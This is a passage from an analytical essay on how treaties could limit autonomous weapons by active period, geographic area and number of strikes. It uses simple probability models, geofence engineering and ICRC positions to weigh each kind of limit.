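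A treaty could avoid most of this dispute by limiting the active period instead of "the attack". The active period starts with a person's action, at a time the weapon can record. Disagreement about when the attack began would then not affect how long the weapon may operate. The underlying idea has some support. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2019) recorded a view that human judgements need to be close in time to attacks to be meaningful, and its chair reported similar language the following year, but neither gave a figure for "close".

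### What can go out of date

A target can lose its military status, as in the ICRC's example of a civilian vehicle that the enemy briefly uses to carry troops. Suppose a commander sees the vehicle carrying soldiers at 14:10 and activates a drone for an hour, with a profile that matches vehicles of that model. The soldiers get out at 14:40, so the commander's judgement about the vehicle is correct for only the first thirty minutes. The vehicle looks the same throughout, so the drone's camera will not detect the change.

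Buildings and bridges can change status too. The ICRC mentions a hotel that houses troops for a time and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. Sari cites the British military manual's example of an enemy headquarters, which stops being a military objective once the formation has moved elsewhere. Tanks and warships, which are military objectives by nature, rarely change status. If states adopted the ICRC's rule that autonomous weapons may strike only military objectives by nature, there would be much less need for a time limit to guard against such changes.

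Even with a restriction on types of target, a limit on duration would be needed because civilians may move near a target before the strike. A tank remains a lawful target when a family takes shelter behind it, but the expected harm to civilians is greater, so the strike may now be disproportionate.

The military advantage of a strike can also change, even when the target stays the same. Destroying a radar just before friendly aircraft fly past may save several crews. Destroying it after the aircraft have landed may achieve much less, so a risk to people in a neighbouring building that would have been acceptable earlier may now be excessive. The ICRC accepts that a commander can weigh a strike on a radar as part of a larger attack on an air-defence system, but only if the larger attack has defined limits. A strike by a drone that is still circling after the raid has ended is hard to fit within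 those limits.

Finally, the information may be old at launch. The ICRC wants it collected and analysed up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. According to Sari, the Danish and Norwegian manuals require the intelligence behind a target to stay current even after the target is on an approved list. Under the Norwegian manual, soldiers who lose sight of a person they mean to attack must identify that person again. Knowledge about the weapon can also become outdated. A sensor that performed well in daylight tests may misidentify vehicles after dark, in rain or when the enemy uses decoys, so a six-hour search that starts in the afternoon may end in conditions that nobody assessed.

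### A simple model of change

The ICRC says that changes become more likely as an operation lasts longer, without saying how much more likely. A standard formula for random events gives a rough answer. Let r be the change rate, meaning how often, on average, something happens that would invalidate the judgement made at activation. Let t be the time since that judgement. The chance of at least one such change is

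P = 1 − exp(−r × t)

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. To see where this comes from, divide the time into very short slices. In each slice the chance of a change is r times the length of the slice, and the judgement survives only if every slice passes without one. Multiplying the chances of survival for all the slices gives exp(−r × t), and P is the remainder.

If a change happens once every four hours on average, r is 0.25 per hour. For an active period of one hour, P is 1 − exp(−0.25), or 22%. The table gives this case and two others, all with invented rates.

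| Average time between changes | 10-minute active period | 1 hour | 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days (perhaps a remote radar site) | 0.07% | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| 4 hours (perhaps a country road) | 4% | 22% | 78% |
| 20 minutes (perhaps a street in a town) | 39% | 95% | Almost 100% |

Ten minutes over the street is far riskier than six hours over the radar site. A single limit for all autonomous weapons would therefore be too strict for some missions or too loose for others, and the right limit depends on how often the target area changes. If a commander will accept at most a 5% chance of a change before the strike, the longest permissible time is about one-twentieth of the average time between changes. That is twelve hours at the radar site, twelve minutes on the country road and one minute in the street.

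The rates of different kinds of change add up. If vehicles on the road change status every eight hours on average, and civilians arrive near a target as often, one or the other invalidates the judgement about every four hours. A commander who considers only the status of the vehicles would set a limit twice as long as it should be.

P is the chance that the judgement goes out of date before the active period ends. The chance that such a change leads to a wrong strike is lower, because the drone may strike before anything changes or never strike at all. If changes occur once every four hours on average and the active period is six hours, P is 78%, but a strike at a random moment in that period has a 48% chance of coming after a change. P also excludes mistakes made at the start, such as the commander misidentifying the vehicles, which a shorter active period would not correct.

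### Where the constant rate fails

Under the formula, a change is equally likely in every minute, but on a road, changes are more likely at some times of day than at others. Suppose they come on average once every ten hours before six in the morning and once every twenty minutes after it. A two-hour active period has an 18% chance of a change if it starts at four o'clock and a 95% chance if it starts at five. A limit in hours alone would not distinguish between these missions, so a commander needs a finishing time as well as a maximum length.

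Some changes also follow a timetable. A vehicle carrying soldiers on a forty-minute trip will almost certainly be empty an hour later, whatever the average rate on that road. The weapon itself causes other changes. An explosion may bring ambulances and relatives to the site within minutes, which matters if the weapon can strike again. An enemy who knows that a drone is searching may move military equipment next to houses or put out decoys.

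The time is also often counted from activation, when it should be counted from the last good look at the situation, which may be much earlier. Suppose the commander relies on a three-hour-old photograph of the country road and activates the drone for only ten minutes. The relevant time is three hours and ten minutes, and the chance of a change is 55%, compared with the 4% in the table. A strict limit on the active period achieves little here without a limit on the age of the information.

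Commanders also have to estimate the rate from very little evidence. Suppose their staff watch a road for eight hours and see no relevant change. Even if changes came every two hours and forty minutes on average, one such watch in twenty would show none. A staff that wanted a conservative bound could plan on that rate, but to keep the chance of a change below 5% it could then allow the drone only about eight minutes. Watching for eight hours to get eight minutes of use is impractical for an army short of time, and many would be tempted to choose an estimate that allowed longer use.

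### Cruise missiles also fly on old information

A cruise missile flying at 880 kilometres an hour takes an hour to reach a target 880 kilometres away, and its planners collected their information before launch. It seems inconsistent to allow this but forbid a drone to search for an hour. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac report a related objection from some states, which argue that a duty to supervise autonomous weapons throughout an attack could make existing fire-and-forget missiles unlawful.

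The formula applies to both the missile and the drone. If the missile's target is a hotel full of troops, and the situation there changes every four hours on average, the chance of a change during the flight is the same 22%. But the missile's planners have to judge only one place at one time. They can study the building and its neighbours, choose a target unlikely to change, such as a bunker, and time the missile to arrive at three in the morning. The drone's user has to judge every object that might match the profile, wherever the drone may strike, throughout an hour of open search.

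The effects of a change also depend on the weapon. A bus that drives into another part of town during the missile's flight is in danger only if the missile goes astray, but one that drives into a drone's search area becomes a possible target because its shape may match the profile.

The United States and Sari both distinguish these cases. According to the American paper, a missile fired at an air-defence system that an operator has already found raises almost the same legal questions as an unguided weapon, even if the missile uses its own sensors to home in on the system. Sari contrasts the Harpy with an anti-radar missile fired at a particular radar.

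The type of weapon doesn't determine what can change before the strike. The old anti-ship Tomahawk was a cruise missile that ended its flight with an open search, during which it also tried to detect enemy radar signals, according to the reference entry *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*.

The comparison justifies a special time limit for open searches, but old information can still be dangerous when the attacker has chosen a location. If the troops have left the hotel and tourists have returned, the missile will kill the tourists. The only safeguards are the general duties to verify targets and cancel unlawful attacks.

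### A fixed clock, renewal or recall

The simplest way to limit duration is a fixed clock, which ends the active period at a time chosen before launch. It needs no radio link, but it cannot respond to events, so the drone keeps searching even if civilians arrive after two minutes. When the time runs out, the weapon has to become harmless. For weapons that nobody can supervise and deactivate, the ICRC wants a mechanism that destroys or neutralises them, with self-deactivation as a backup. Mines already use such timers, which sometimes fail.

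With renewal, the weapon stops unless a person reassesses the situation and extends the period. American policy leaves room for both methods. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, annotated by the American think tank CNAS (2023), calls for confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe that matches the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must stop or obtain further input from its operator. The directive does not set a specific timeframe.

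Renewal helps only if the person learns something new. Suppose a drone searches the country road for six hours in periods of ten minutes, with 35 renewals. The chance that something will change during the six hours is still 78%, but a person who notices every change at each renewal can stop the drone within ten minutes of it. For that person, the chance that the judgement is out of date is 4% just before each look. If the person notices only half of the changes, that chance settles at about 8%. If the person renews without looking, it climbs towards 78%, as it would with no renewals.

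There is a realistic danger that operators will extend an attack without checking the current situation. The ICRC (2019) warned that human supervision doesn't solve every problem, because people trust machines too readily, lose track of the situation and feel less responsible when a machine stands between them and the harm. The law may not prevent this either. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac point out that a new attack presumably requires new legal assessments, while resuming a suspended attack may not. If an extension counts as continuing the old attack, an operator could argue that no new assessment is needed. A renewal clause would have to require one explicitly, along with up-to-date information.

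Recall lets a person end the active period at any moment, so it can respond faster than renewal if someone is watching and the link works. Some weapons can already be reached in flight. Warrior Maven's *Why the Navy Needs More Tomahawk Missiles* describes how newer Tomahawks can receive new target information on the way. Some states object to a general duty of supervision. They argue that IHL requires only feasible precautions and that supervision adds little where fighting takes place at machine speed. This objection is strong for a ship's gun firing at a missile five seconds away, but weak for a drone that circles for six hours.

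When jamming cuts the link, a drone that depends on renewal stops, while one that depends on recall keeps searching and nobody can stop it. Armed forces that buy autonomous weapons because of jamming will prefer recall, since an enemy can disable a drone that needs renewal with a jammer, although a failed recall is more dangerous. A user can combine all three methods by setting a fixed time limit, extending it by renewal while the link works, and cutting it short by recall if something changes. The initial period then has to be short enough to be acceptable without any further human action, in case the enemy jams the weapon straight after launch.

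## Limits on area: what lies inside the boundary

While a limit on duration restricts how long the judgement made at activation has to stay correct, a limit on area restricts how much ground it has to cover. Each extra square kilometre brings more places and objects to consider, but how many more depends on what is there.

### Permitted, searched and affected ground

The permitted area is where the weapon may strike. It differs from the ground the weapon's sensor passes over and from the ground where an explosion can hurt people or damage things.

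Suppose a drone may strike anywhere in a square of 10 by 10 kilometres, an area of 100 square kilometres. With a camera that covers a strip 200 metres wide, a drone flying at the Harpy's top speed searches about 6 square kilometres in ten minutes. If its warhead can injure people up to 50 metres away, one explosion affects less than 0.01 square kilometres. The user still has to study the whole permitted area, because nobody knows before launch which part of it the drone will search. The size of the area searched determines how many objects the drone is likely to come across.

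A weapon's effects can cross the boundary, so a strike 20 metres inside it can injure someone 30 metres outside. Military analysts often describe a warhead by its lethal area, which Washburn's *Notes on Firing Theory* defines as π times the average of the squared lethal radius. This figure is a poor guide to how close to the boundary a weapon may safely strike, because it is an average, which some explosions exceed, and because it counts only targets that the weapon destroys or kills. Fragments can injure people well beyond the lethal radius.

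### How a smaller area helps the user

A smaller area usually contains fewer objects that could trigger a strike, and the user can look at all of it shortly before activating the weapon. A reconnaissance drone that covers one square kilometre in under two minutes needs about 2 hours and 40 minutes to cover 100 square kilometres once. By then, its first pictures are more than two and a half hours old.

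In the ICRC's view, activating a weapon against troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it, or if the user doesn't know what else in the area could trigger it. Surveying a square kilometre of farmland lets the user answer both points, which drawing a large circle on a map probably does not.

### The expected number of wrong triggers

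A look-alike is an object similar enough to the target profile that the weapon might mistake it for a target. If the weapon searches an area once, the expected number of wrong triggers is

N = d × A × p

where d is the number of look-alikes per square kilometre, A is the area searched in square kilometres, and p is the chance that the weapon mistakes any one look-alike for a target. The formula comes from research on munitions that search large areas, including a paper from the US Air Force Institute of Technology by Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*.

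In this hypothetical example, which uses invented densities, a weapon has a 1% chance of mistaking a civilian lorry for a military one and is used on two missions. The first covers one square kilometre of a town and contains 20 such lorries. The second covers 100 square kilometres of empty country and contains five, or 0.05 per square kilometre.

| Permitted area | Size | Look-alikes | Expected wrong triggers | Chance of at least one |
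|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a town | 1 km² | 20 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Empty country | 100 km² | 5 | 0.05 | 5% |
| The same country without its one village | 98 km² | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |

The area in the town is a hundredth the size of the one in the country, but four times as dangerous. The user would have to shrink the town area to a quarter of a square kilometre to bring the risk down to the same level. A treaty that capped the permitted area at, say, 10 square kilometres would allow the mission in the town but forbid the less dangerous one in the country.

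In the last row of the table, four of the five lorries are assumed to be in a village of two square kilometres. Leaving out the village reduces the area by 2% and the expected wrong triggers by 80%, so the shape and position of an area can matter far more than its size. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, allow for this by letting the density vary along the munition's path.

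The final column uses a second formula from the same research. If look-alikes are scattered at random, the chance of no wrong trigger is exp(−N), and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−N). For a drone with one warhead, this slightly overstates the danger, because the drone may hit a real target before it reaches a look-alike.

The law does not set an acceptable value for N. The ICRC's test is whether the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger a strike. A strict lawyer might say that a mission with five known look-alikes fails this test, whatever the sensor's error rate. A more lenient one might accept a 5% chance if the military advantage is large. The formula can be used to compare the risks of two missions, but not to decide whether either is lawful.

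### Where the numbers come from

Engineers can estimate p by carrying the sensor over test ranges on an aircraft and counting its mistakes. The result also depends on how weak a match they set the sensor to accept. Accepting weaker matches finds more targets but causes more mistakes. In one of Kish and colleagues' examples, a munition looks for a single target in an area with 25 look-alikes on average. At the setting that finds the target most often, it attacks the target in 53.5% of searches and a look-alike in 31.8%. If the designer allows wrong attacks in no more than 20% of searches, it attacks the target in only 48.3%.

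The density d depends on the place and the target profile. Jacques points out that a munition searching for a Scud missile launcher in a desert will make far fewer false attacks than one searching for a command van around a highway intersection. An enemy can also raise d by putting out decoys or by using a type of lorry that civilians also commonly use.

Attackers have their own reason to avoid places with many objects that resemble the target, because an expendable drone that hits the wrong lorry can't attack again. By Jacques's formula, a munition that searches 50 square kilometres for one target has a 62% chance of success if its false-attack rate is one per 1,000 square kilometres, but only a 13% chance if the rate is one per 10 square kilometres. Both figures assume an 80% chance of recognising the target and an 80% chance of destroying it. The rate for the town in the table is higher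 still, at one per 5 square kilometres. Attackers have less reason to avoid such places when drones are cheap and they can send many.

### How a geofence works

To set a geofence, the user draws the boundary as a polygon and loads the coordinates of its corners before launch. During flight, the weapon repeatedly estimates its position and checks whether that point is inside the polygon. One way to check is to draw a straight line outwards from the point and count how often it crosses the boundary. An odd number of crossings means the point is inside.

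Most published engineering work on geofences concerns civilian drones. Some fences keep a drone inside an area, and others keep it out of one, such as an airport. A weapon could use both, with an outer boundary around the permitted area and smaller exclusion zones around any villages, hospitals or schools inside it.

Engineers at NASA built a geofencing device called Safeguard for small and midsize drones. In *SAFEGUARD*, Young, Dill and colleagues describe three nested boundaries. The outermost is the hard boundary, which the drone must never cross. If the drone reaches a second boundary inside it, the device cuts the motors or opens a parachute. The gap between these two boundaries is the furthest the drone could travel after that. A warning boundary further in gives the autopilot or the pilot a chance to turn back first. Both gaps depend on how the drone is flying, so a faster drone has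 to turn back earlier.

Safeguard works separately from the autopilot. Young and colleagues explain that commercial drones typically run the fence on the same processor as the autopilot, so a single fault can disable both. They also argue that satellite positioning alone cannot guarantee that a drone stays inside the boundary, so they add a network of small radio transmitters on the ground as a second source of position data. An army could install these transmitters around its own base, but it could hardly do so in a valley 200 kilometres behind enemy lines.

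A weapon's geofence must keep the strike inside the boundary as well as the aircraft, which a civilian geofence does not have to do. The camera on a drone inside the permitted area can detect a lorry outside it, so the software must calculate the lorry's position from the drone's own position, the direction of the camera and the distance. An error of one degree in the camera's direction puts an object two kilometres away about 35 metres from its true place. Locating a radar with a radio receiver like the Harpy's is harder, because a single reading gives the radar's direction but not a reliable distance. The drone would have to take readings from several places to determine which side of the boundary the radar is on.

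### How wrong the position can be

Many guided weapons combine a satellite receiver with an inertial navigation system, which measures acceleration and rotation to calculate how far the weapon has moved. The satellite signal keeps correcting this calculation. When the weapon loses the signal, small measurement errors build up.

The U.S. Air Force's *Joint Direct Attack Munition GBU-31/32/38* gives accuracy figures for the JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one. The kit's circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle within which half the bombs land, is 5 metres or less with satellite signals, and 30 metres or less without them on flights of up to 100 seconds. JDAM is not an autonomous weapon, since a person chooses the coordinates, but a drone with the same equipment would also be less accurate without satellite signals.

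Half the bombs land outside that circle, so the CEP is too small to use as a safety margin. If the errors follow the usual bell curve and are equally likely in every direction, the chance of an error larger than R is

P = 2<sup>−(R/CEP)²</sup>

For a 1% chance, R has to be about 2.6 times the CEP, or 13 metres with satellite signals and 77 metres after 100 seconds without them.

The Air Force gives no figure for longer flights, although a loitering munition may search for hours. As a rough extrapolation, a constant error in the weapon's estimated speed would increase a CEP of 30 metres after 100 seconds to 180 metres after ten minutes, because the position error grows in proportion to time. A constant error in its estimated acceleration would increase the CEP to 1,080 metres over the same period, because the position error grows with the square of the time.

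A better inertial system slows this growth. So does comparing camera images of the ground with stored ones, as the Russian Molniya's computer apparently did in Zaporizhzhia, although this works poorly over water or fresh snow. Errors also occur in ordinary flight. In one test case for RTLola, a system for monitoring drones during flight, a reconnaissance drone crossed its fence several times. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020) gives flawed position estimates as a possible reason.

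### How wide the margin has to be

Because of these errors, the weapon should stop striking some distance before it reaches the boundary. Civil aviation authorities already ask drone operators to calculate such margins. Finland's regulator, Traficom, wants them to allow for navigation accuracy, how closely the drone keeps to its path, map errors and delays. Operators must then add a buffer to protect people a falling drone might hit. Britain's CAA makes applicants explain how they arrived at the size of each margin. A treaty on autonomous weapons could require a similar explanation even if states could not agree on how wide the margin should be.

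The distance a weapon travels during the reaction time can make up most of the buffer. *EU H2020 Gauss project. Geo-Fencing Software System* (2019) allows 20 seconds for decisions, so a drone flying at 128.6 metres a second needs a buffer of about 2.6 kilometres. At its top speed, the Harpy would travel about one kilometre in 20 seconds. Software that reacts in two seconds would cut that to about 100 metres.

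The table shows how the margin adds up for a drone at that speed with JDAM's accuracy. The reaction time, map error and blast distance are assumptions, and the last column uses the extrapolation above.

| | With satellite signals | 100 seconds after losing them | 10 minutes after losing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position error (1% chance of more) | 13 m | 77 m | 460 to 2,780 m |
| Flight during a 2-second reaction | 103 m | 103 m | 103 m |
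| Map error | 10 m | 10 m | 10 m |
| Blast and fragments | 50 m | 50 m | 50 m |
| Total margin | 176 m | 240 m | about 630 to 2,950 m |
| Usable part of a square 1 km wide | 42% | 27% | None |
| Usable part of a square 10 km wide | 93% | 91% | 17% to 76% |

The margin takes up little of a large area but can fill a small one. A rule that required very small areas would be hard to enforce with a geofence wherever the enemy jams satellite signals, unless the weapon had another reliable way to find its position. A moving target may also be inside the boundary when the drone selects it and outside when the drone arrives. A lorry at 60 kilometres an hour travels 167 metres during a ten-second dive.

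No reasonable margin protects against spoofing, in which an enemy transmits false satellite signals. The weapon may then calculate a precise position that is several kilometres wrong. It can detect this only by comparing the satellite position with an independent estimate.

### What the weapon should do when it is unsure

A civilian drone that crosses its boundary can usually land. *DesCert* (2022) describes a procedure in which a drone that breaches its fence has five seconds to get back inside the margin. If it fails, it lands, reports its location and ends the mission. A loitering munition that did this would leave an explosive warhead on the ground, where a child or the enemy could find it.

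A safer sequence would start with the weapon's software holding fire unless the boundary enclosed every place where the explosion might plausibly occur, along with the ground it would affect. As the position error grew, the area in which the drone could strike would shrink, eventually to nothing. The drone could keep flying for a set time in case the signal returned, but would then have to make itself harmless, as it would when a fixed clock runs out. Even self-destruction requires some estimate of the drone's position, because debris from an explosion in the air can also fall on people.

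An enemy could exploit this rule by jamming satellite signals until the drones aborted their attacks. Armed forces that expect jamming will be tempted to let the drones strike even when their position estimate is poor. A commander who allows this can no longer depend on the area limit, whatever coordinates the drones have stored.

### Traffic across the boundary

A geofence restricts the weapon, but everyone else can still cross the boundary. The formula for wrong triggers treats look-alikes as a fixed population, an assumption that suits parked lorries better than traffic on a road. Research on search often makes this assumption openly, as in the 1993 paper *Optimal Search Density for a Stationary Target Among Stationary False Targets*.

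A simple correction adds the arrivals:

N = (n + f × t) × p

Here n is the number of look-alikes inside at the start, f is the number that enter per hour, and t is the length of the search in hours. Suppose the 100 square kilometres hold five lorries at the start and ten more enter every hour. In ten minutes, the drone could encounter six or seven lorries, and the expected number of wrong triggers is about 0.07. In six hours, it could encounter 65, and the expected number is 0.65, thirteen times the figure in the first table. The correction assumes that the drone examines every lorry once. A narrow camera would miss some lorries, which would lower the expected number of wrong triggers.

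Repeated looks at the same object can raise the chance of a mistake. A drone with a wider sensor might pass over the same parked lorry 22 times in six hours. The chance of a mistake stays near 1% if the drone tends to classify the lorry the same way each time, but rises to about 20% if each look carries an independent chance of error because the light and angle differ. The true figure is probably between these, and a test that shows the sensor each vehicle only once will not reveal it.

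Traffic also quickly makes part of the survey out of date. A vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour crosses a square one kilometre wide in 72 seconds, so hardly any of the moving vehicles that a reconnaissance drone sees there will remain five minutes later. The survey still gives reliable information about houses, parked vehicles and the amount of traffic, but the user has to treat the traffic as a rate of change, as in the model for limits on duration.

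People on foot do not match a vehicle's profile, so N excludes them, even though their arrival near a target can make a strike disproportionate.

### Keeping civilians out

The user can also try to change what lies inside the boundary by fencing off a military compound or declaring an exclusion zone. Armies have long put fences and warning signs around minefields for the same reason. There is hardly anyone to keep out on the high seas far from shipping lanes and fishing areas, which is another of the ICRC's examples.

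In the formula, a geofence reduces A and an exclusion zone reduces d. If nine-tenths of the lorries left the part of the town in the example, the expected number of wrong triggers would fall from 0.2 to 0.02, which is lower than in the open country. Exclusion also protects bystanders, because people who have left cannot be standing beside a real target. An exclusion zone still works if the weapon's navigation fails, provided the weapon stays inside the zone.

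Excluding civilians by warning them works only if they hear the warning, understand it and are able to leave, and some will be too old, too ill or too frightened to go. Those who stay remain civilians, and a warning does not permit the attacker to treat everything that moves in the zone as a target. The ICRC therefore asks users to exclude civilians "effectively and legitimately". An army may not drive people out of a town merely to make it easier to use autonomous weapons there.

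At sea, the user also has to decide how far the warning zone should extend beyond the permitted area. A merchant ship at 20 knots covers 37 kilometres in an hour. If a weapon is active for an hour and nobody patrols the zone, a ship that missed the warning could reach the permitted area from up to 37 kilometres away. The user therefore has to know that a belt of that width is empty at activation. With an active period of ten minutes, a belt of about 6 kilometres is enough. The belt could be narrower if patrol boats can stop the ship or a supervisor watching a radar can stop the weapon.

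All this is easiest for a defender. A navy can watch the water around its own ships, and a base commander can close a road. Someone who sends a Harpy 200 kilometres behind enemy lines can do neither, and a public warning would lead the crew of the target radar to switch it off. They have to find an area that is already almost empty, draw the boundary around it, and rely on the weapon to determine its own position correctly.

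## Limits on scale: how many strikes and how many weapons

A user who has found an almost empty area and set a short active period still has to decide how many weapons to send. The ICRC's 2021 position calls this "scale" without defining it. The ICRC's 2024 draft provisions limit the number of engagements each weapon can carry out, while its later paper on IHL recommends limiting the number of strikes in a single operation, which could involve many weapons. The two limits have the same effect on one drone with four missiles, but with 300 drones carrying one warhead each, only the limit per operation would restrict the total number of strikes.

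### What a strike cap counts

Scale can mean how many strikes one weapon makes, how many weapons a user launches together, how much explosive force they deliver in total, or how often the user launches more. A strike cap, the largest number of strikes that a weapon or group of weapons may make without a new human decision, controls only some of these.

| Meaning of scale | Example | Does a cap on each weapon limit it? | Does a cap on the whole group limit it? |
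|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes per weapon | A reusable drone with eight missiles | Yes | Yes, though one drone could use the whole allowance |
| Weapons launched together | 300 single-use drones | No | It limits their strikes, but not how many are in the air |
| Total force | Twenty 900 kg bombs, or twenty 3 kg warheads | No | Only if the warheads are of similar size |
| Repeated launches | Ten strikes, ten times a day, for a week | No | No, because each new decision restarts the count |

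The maximum number of strikes from one launch is the number of weapons multiplied by the cap on strikes per weapon. A cap of one strike per weapon would still allow 300 single-use drones to make 300 strikes, since each can strike only once anyway. Under the same cap, a reusable drone carrying eight missiles could fire only one. A treaty that capped only the strikes per weapon would therefore restrict expensive aircraft but not cheap munitions, which would give armies another reason to buy the munitions.

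Lawyers could also argue about what counts as the "weapon". If it is a truck that launches 20 drones, a per-weapon cap covers all 20, but an army can avoid the cap by sending more trucks.

Until recently, the supply of pilots limited how many drones an army could use at once. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled about 100 small drones close to Russian airbases and released them to strike together. According to the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), each drone reportedly had its own pilot. An autonomous weapon needs no pilot, so an army can add more of them without training a pilot for each one.

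A limit on the number of strikes needs a definition of "strike". InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg article, describes a demonstration on a Maryland farm by Auterion, a drone software company. An operator looked at a tank through the lead drone's camera, marked five spots on it and pressed one button. Five drones then flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the tank with chalk bombs. A person chose the tank, so this was not an autonomous attack, but autonomous drones could strike in the same way. The ICRC would count the five hits as one attack, because it treats the engagement of one object as a single attack, whether the weapon makes one strike or several at once. Counting objects tracks how many targets a commander's judgement has to cover, but the number of warheads is a better guide to the danger for people nearby.

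A cap makes least sense for defence against missiles. If 50 drones attack a ship whose guns may fire at only ten before someone renews permission, the delay could sink the ship while protecting hardly any civilians. Defense One (2021) reported that General John Murray, then head of the US Army's Futures Command, said in January 2021 that a person might make the first decision in such a defence, but "I'm just not sure any human can keep up with a drone swarm". This is a good reason to exempt weapons that shoot down projectiles. It does not apply to drones that search a road for lorries, because the lorries will usually still be there after someone has looked at the results so far.

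### Damage before a person can step in

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, the American defence analyst Paul Scharre (2016) explains why numbers matter even for weapons that seldom fail. He assumes that an autonomous weapon works properly and lawfully most of the time, and asks how much damage it could cause when it fails, before a person corrects it or it stops operating. He calls this the weapon's "damage potential". It depends on how powerful the weapon's warheads are, how many it carries, how quickly and how far away it can strike, and how long a person takes to notice the failure and respond.

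Scharre compares four weapons that all have the same faulty radar seeker. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen, so it has little chance to find anything else. The Harpy searches a wide area for hours and is more likely to come across a wrong object, but it can hit only one. A reusable drone that needs an operator's approval before firing each missile might make one mistake, after which the operator can refuse further strikes. The same drone without an operator could keep hitting wrong objects until it ran out of missiles. Neither reusable drone existed when Scharre wrote.

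After a wrong strike, a commander can stop launching HARMs or Harpies. But Scharre points out that the Harpies already in the air may be impossible to recall. If each weapon can strike only once, the number launched before the commander learns the result of the first strike determines how bad the failure can get.

Scharre gives no formula, but a simple one captures much of the argument. If every weapon has the same fault, the largest number of wrong strikes is

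W = n × min(m, r × T)

A fault can cause at most n × min(m, rT) wrong strikes, where n is the number of weapons, m is the number of strikes each can make, r is the number each makes per hour, T is the number of hours until a person stops them, and "min" means the smaller of the two values. Suppose 20 drones each carry eight missiles and can fire one every five minutes. If an operator needs 15 minutes to notice the fault and stop them, each drone makes up to three wrong strikes, for a total of 60. Without a radio link, the operator can't stop them, and the total can reach 160. A cap of two strikes per drone limits the total to 40 with or without the link, and a cap of ten strikes for the whole group limits it to ten.

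Scharre pays special attention to n because identical weapons run the same software and share its flaws. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight American F-22 fighters suffered a total computer failure as they crossed the international date line. Testing had missed the problem, even though the date line was well known. Scharre argues that thousands of soldiers, by contrast, are extremely unlikely to all make the same mistake in the same way.

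This argument holds even if autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes than people on average, so evidence of their accuracy does not refute it. But the argument exaggerates the difference between people and machines. Soldiers who all work from the same wrong map or intelligence report can make the same mistake. Engineers can also correct a software fault in every copy once they find it, though the weapons may already have struck by then.

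### One hundred munitions with a 2% error rate

If a user launches 100 single-use munitions, each with a 2% chance of making a wrong strike, the average outcome is two wrong strikes. The actual number may vary a little or a lot from that average, depending on whether the munitions fail separately or together.

If the faults are independent, for example because a few seekers have loose connections, the chance of exactly k wrong strikes is

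P(k) = C(100, k) × 0.02<sup>k</sup> × 0.98<sup>100−k</sup>

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k munitions out of 100. Adding up the results for ten and above gives a chance of about 1 in 29,000.

In another hypothetical case, the munitions are mechanically perfect but share a software fault. In a certain kind of low sunlight, they all mistake civilian lorries for rocket launchers, and one launch in 50 takes place in that light. For simplicity, we assume that every munition launched in that light finds a lorry before it finds a launcher.

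| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong strikes | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of none | 13% | 98% |
| Chance of 10 or more | About 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Chance of 100 | Practically zero | 1 in 50 |

The munitions with the shared fault look safer most of the time. If an army launched them ten times, it would have an 82% chance of seeing no wrong strikes. Tests can mislead in the same way. A hundred test flights on one cloudy afternoon provide plenty of evidence about loose connections, but almost none about low sunlight. To find shared faults, testers have to vary the conditions as well as repeat the flights.

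Real weapons have both kinds of fault. If a shared fault accounts for half of the 2%, the chance of ten or more wrong strikes is still about 1 in 100. Fixing every loose connection would hardly change that figure. Running different software on half of the munitions would help more. If each version independently had a 2% chance of failing, the chance that all 100 failed together would fall to 1 in 2,500, although the chance of at least 50 wrong strikes would rise to about 4%.

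Software is only one source of shared errors. All 100 munitions may carry the same outdated list of targets or receive the same false satellite signal.

The 2% is also an invented figure, and real ones are hard to obtain. Scharre recalls that the physicist Richard Feynman found NASA estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle ranging from 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. The worst case under a cap does not depend on any such estimate. If the group may make ten strikes before a new decision, no more than ten can be wrong.

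### Launching in batches

An army that wants 100 strikes under a cap of ten could launch ten batches of ten and check the results after each. If the faults are independent, this achieves little. Each batch has an 18% chance of including at least one wrong strike, and completing all ten batches still produces two wrong strikes on average. A commander who stopped after a single wrong strike would usually be reacting to bad luck.

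With the shared fault, all ten strikes in the first batch are wrong, and anyone who checks the results can tell that this isn't bad luck. If the commander stops there, the worst case is 10 wrong strikes instead of 100. If each check has only a 50% chance of revealing the fault, a launch in the light that triggers it leads to about 20 wrong strikes on average. If nobody checks, all 100 strikes are wrong, the same as without batches.

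A first batch of one munition may not reveal a fault. For example, if munitions mistake lorries for rocket launchers, the fault stays hidden until one of them encounters a lorry. A single munition may go straight to a real launcher, which would make the others look safe. A larger first batch encounters more of what is in the area, but also makes more wrong strikes if the fault is there.

The gap between batches has to be long enough for the user to learn the results of the previous one. If drones fly for ten minutes and inspecting what they hit takes another 20, ten batches take about five hours. A Harpy that can stay up for nine hours might not strike until the end, so ten batches could take almost four days. If the user launched a batch every half hour, all 100 Harpies would be in the air before anyone had learned much from the first ten. A shorter active period therefore also makes a limit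 on scale more practical.

Launching weapons in batches makes many attacks less effective, because they depend on numbers. If a defence can shoot down eight drones in each wave, 92 of 100 drones get through when they arrive together, but only 20 do when they arrive in tens. Commanders will be most reluctant to stagger their launches when defences are strong. A compromise is to send the first batch against an isolated target, check the results, and then launch the rest together. That would reveal a sensor fault that occurs at the isolated target, but not one that depends on conditions at the main target.

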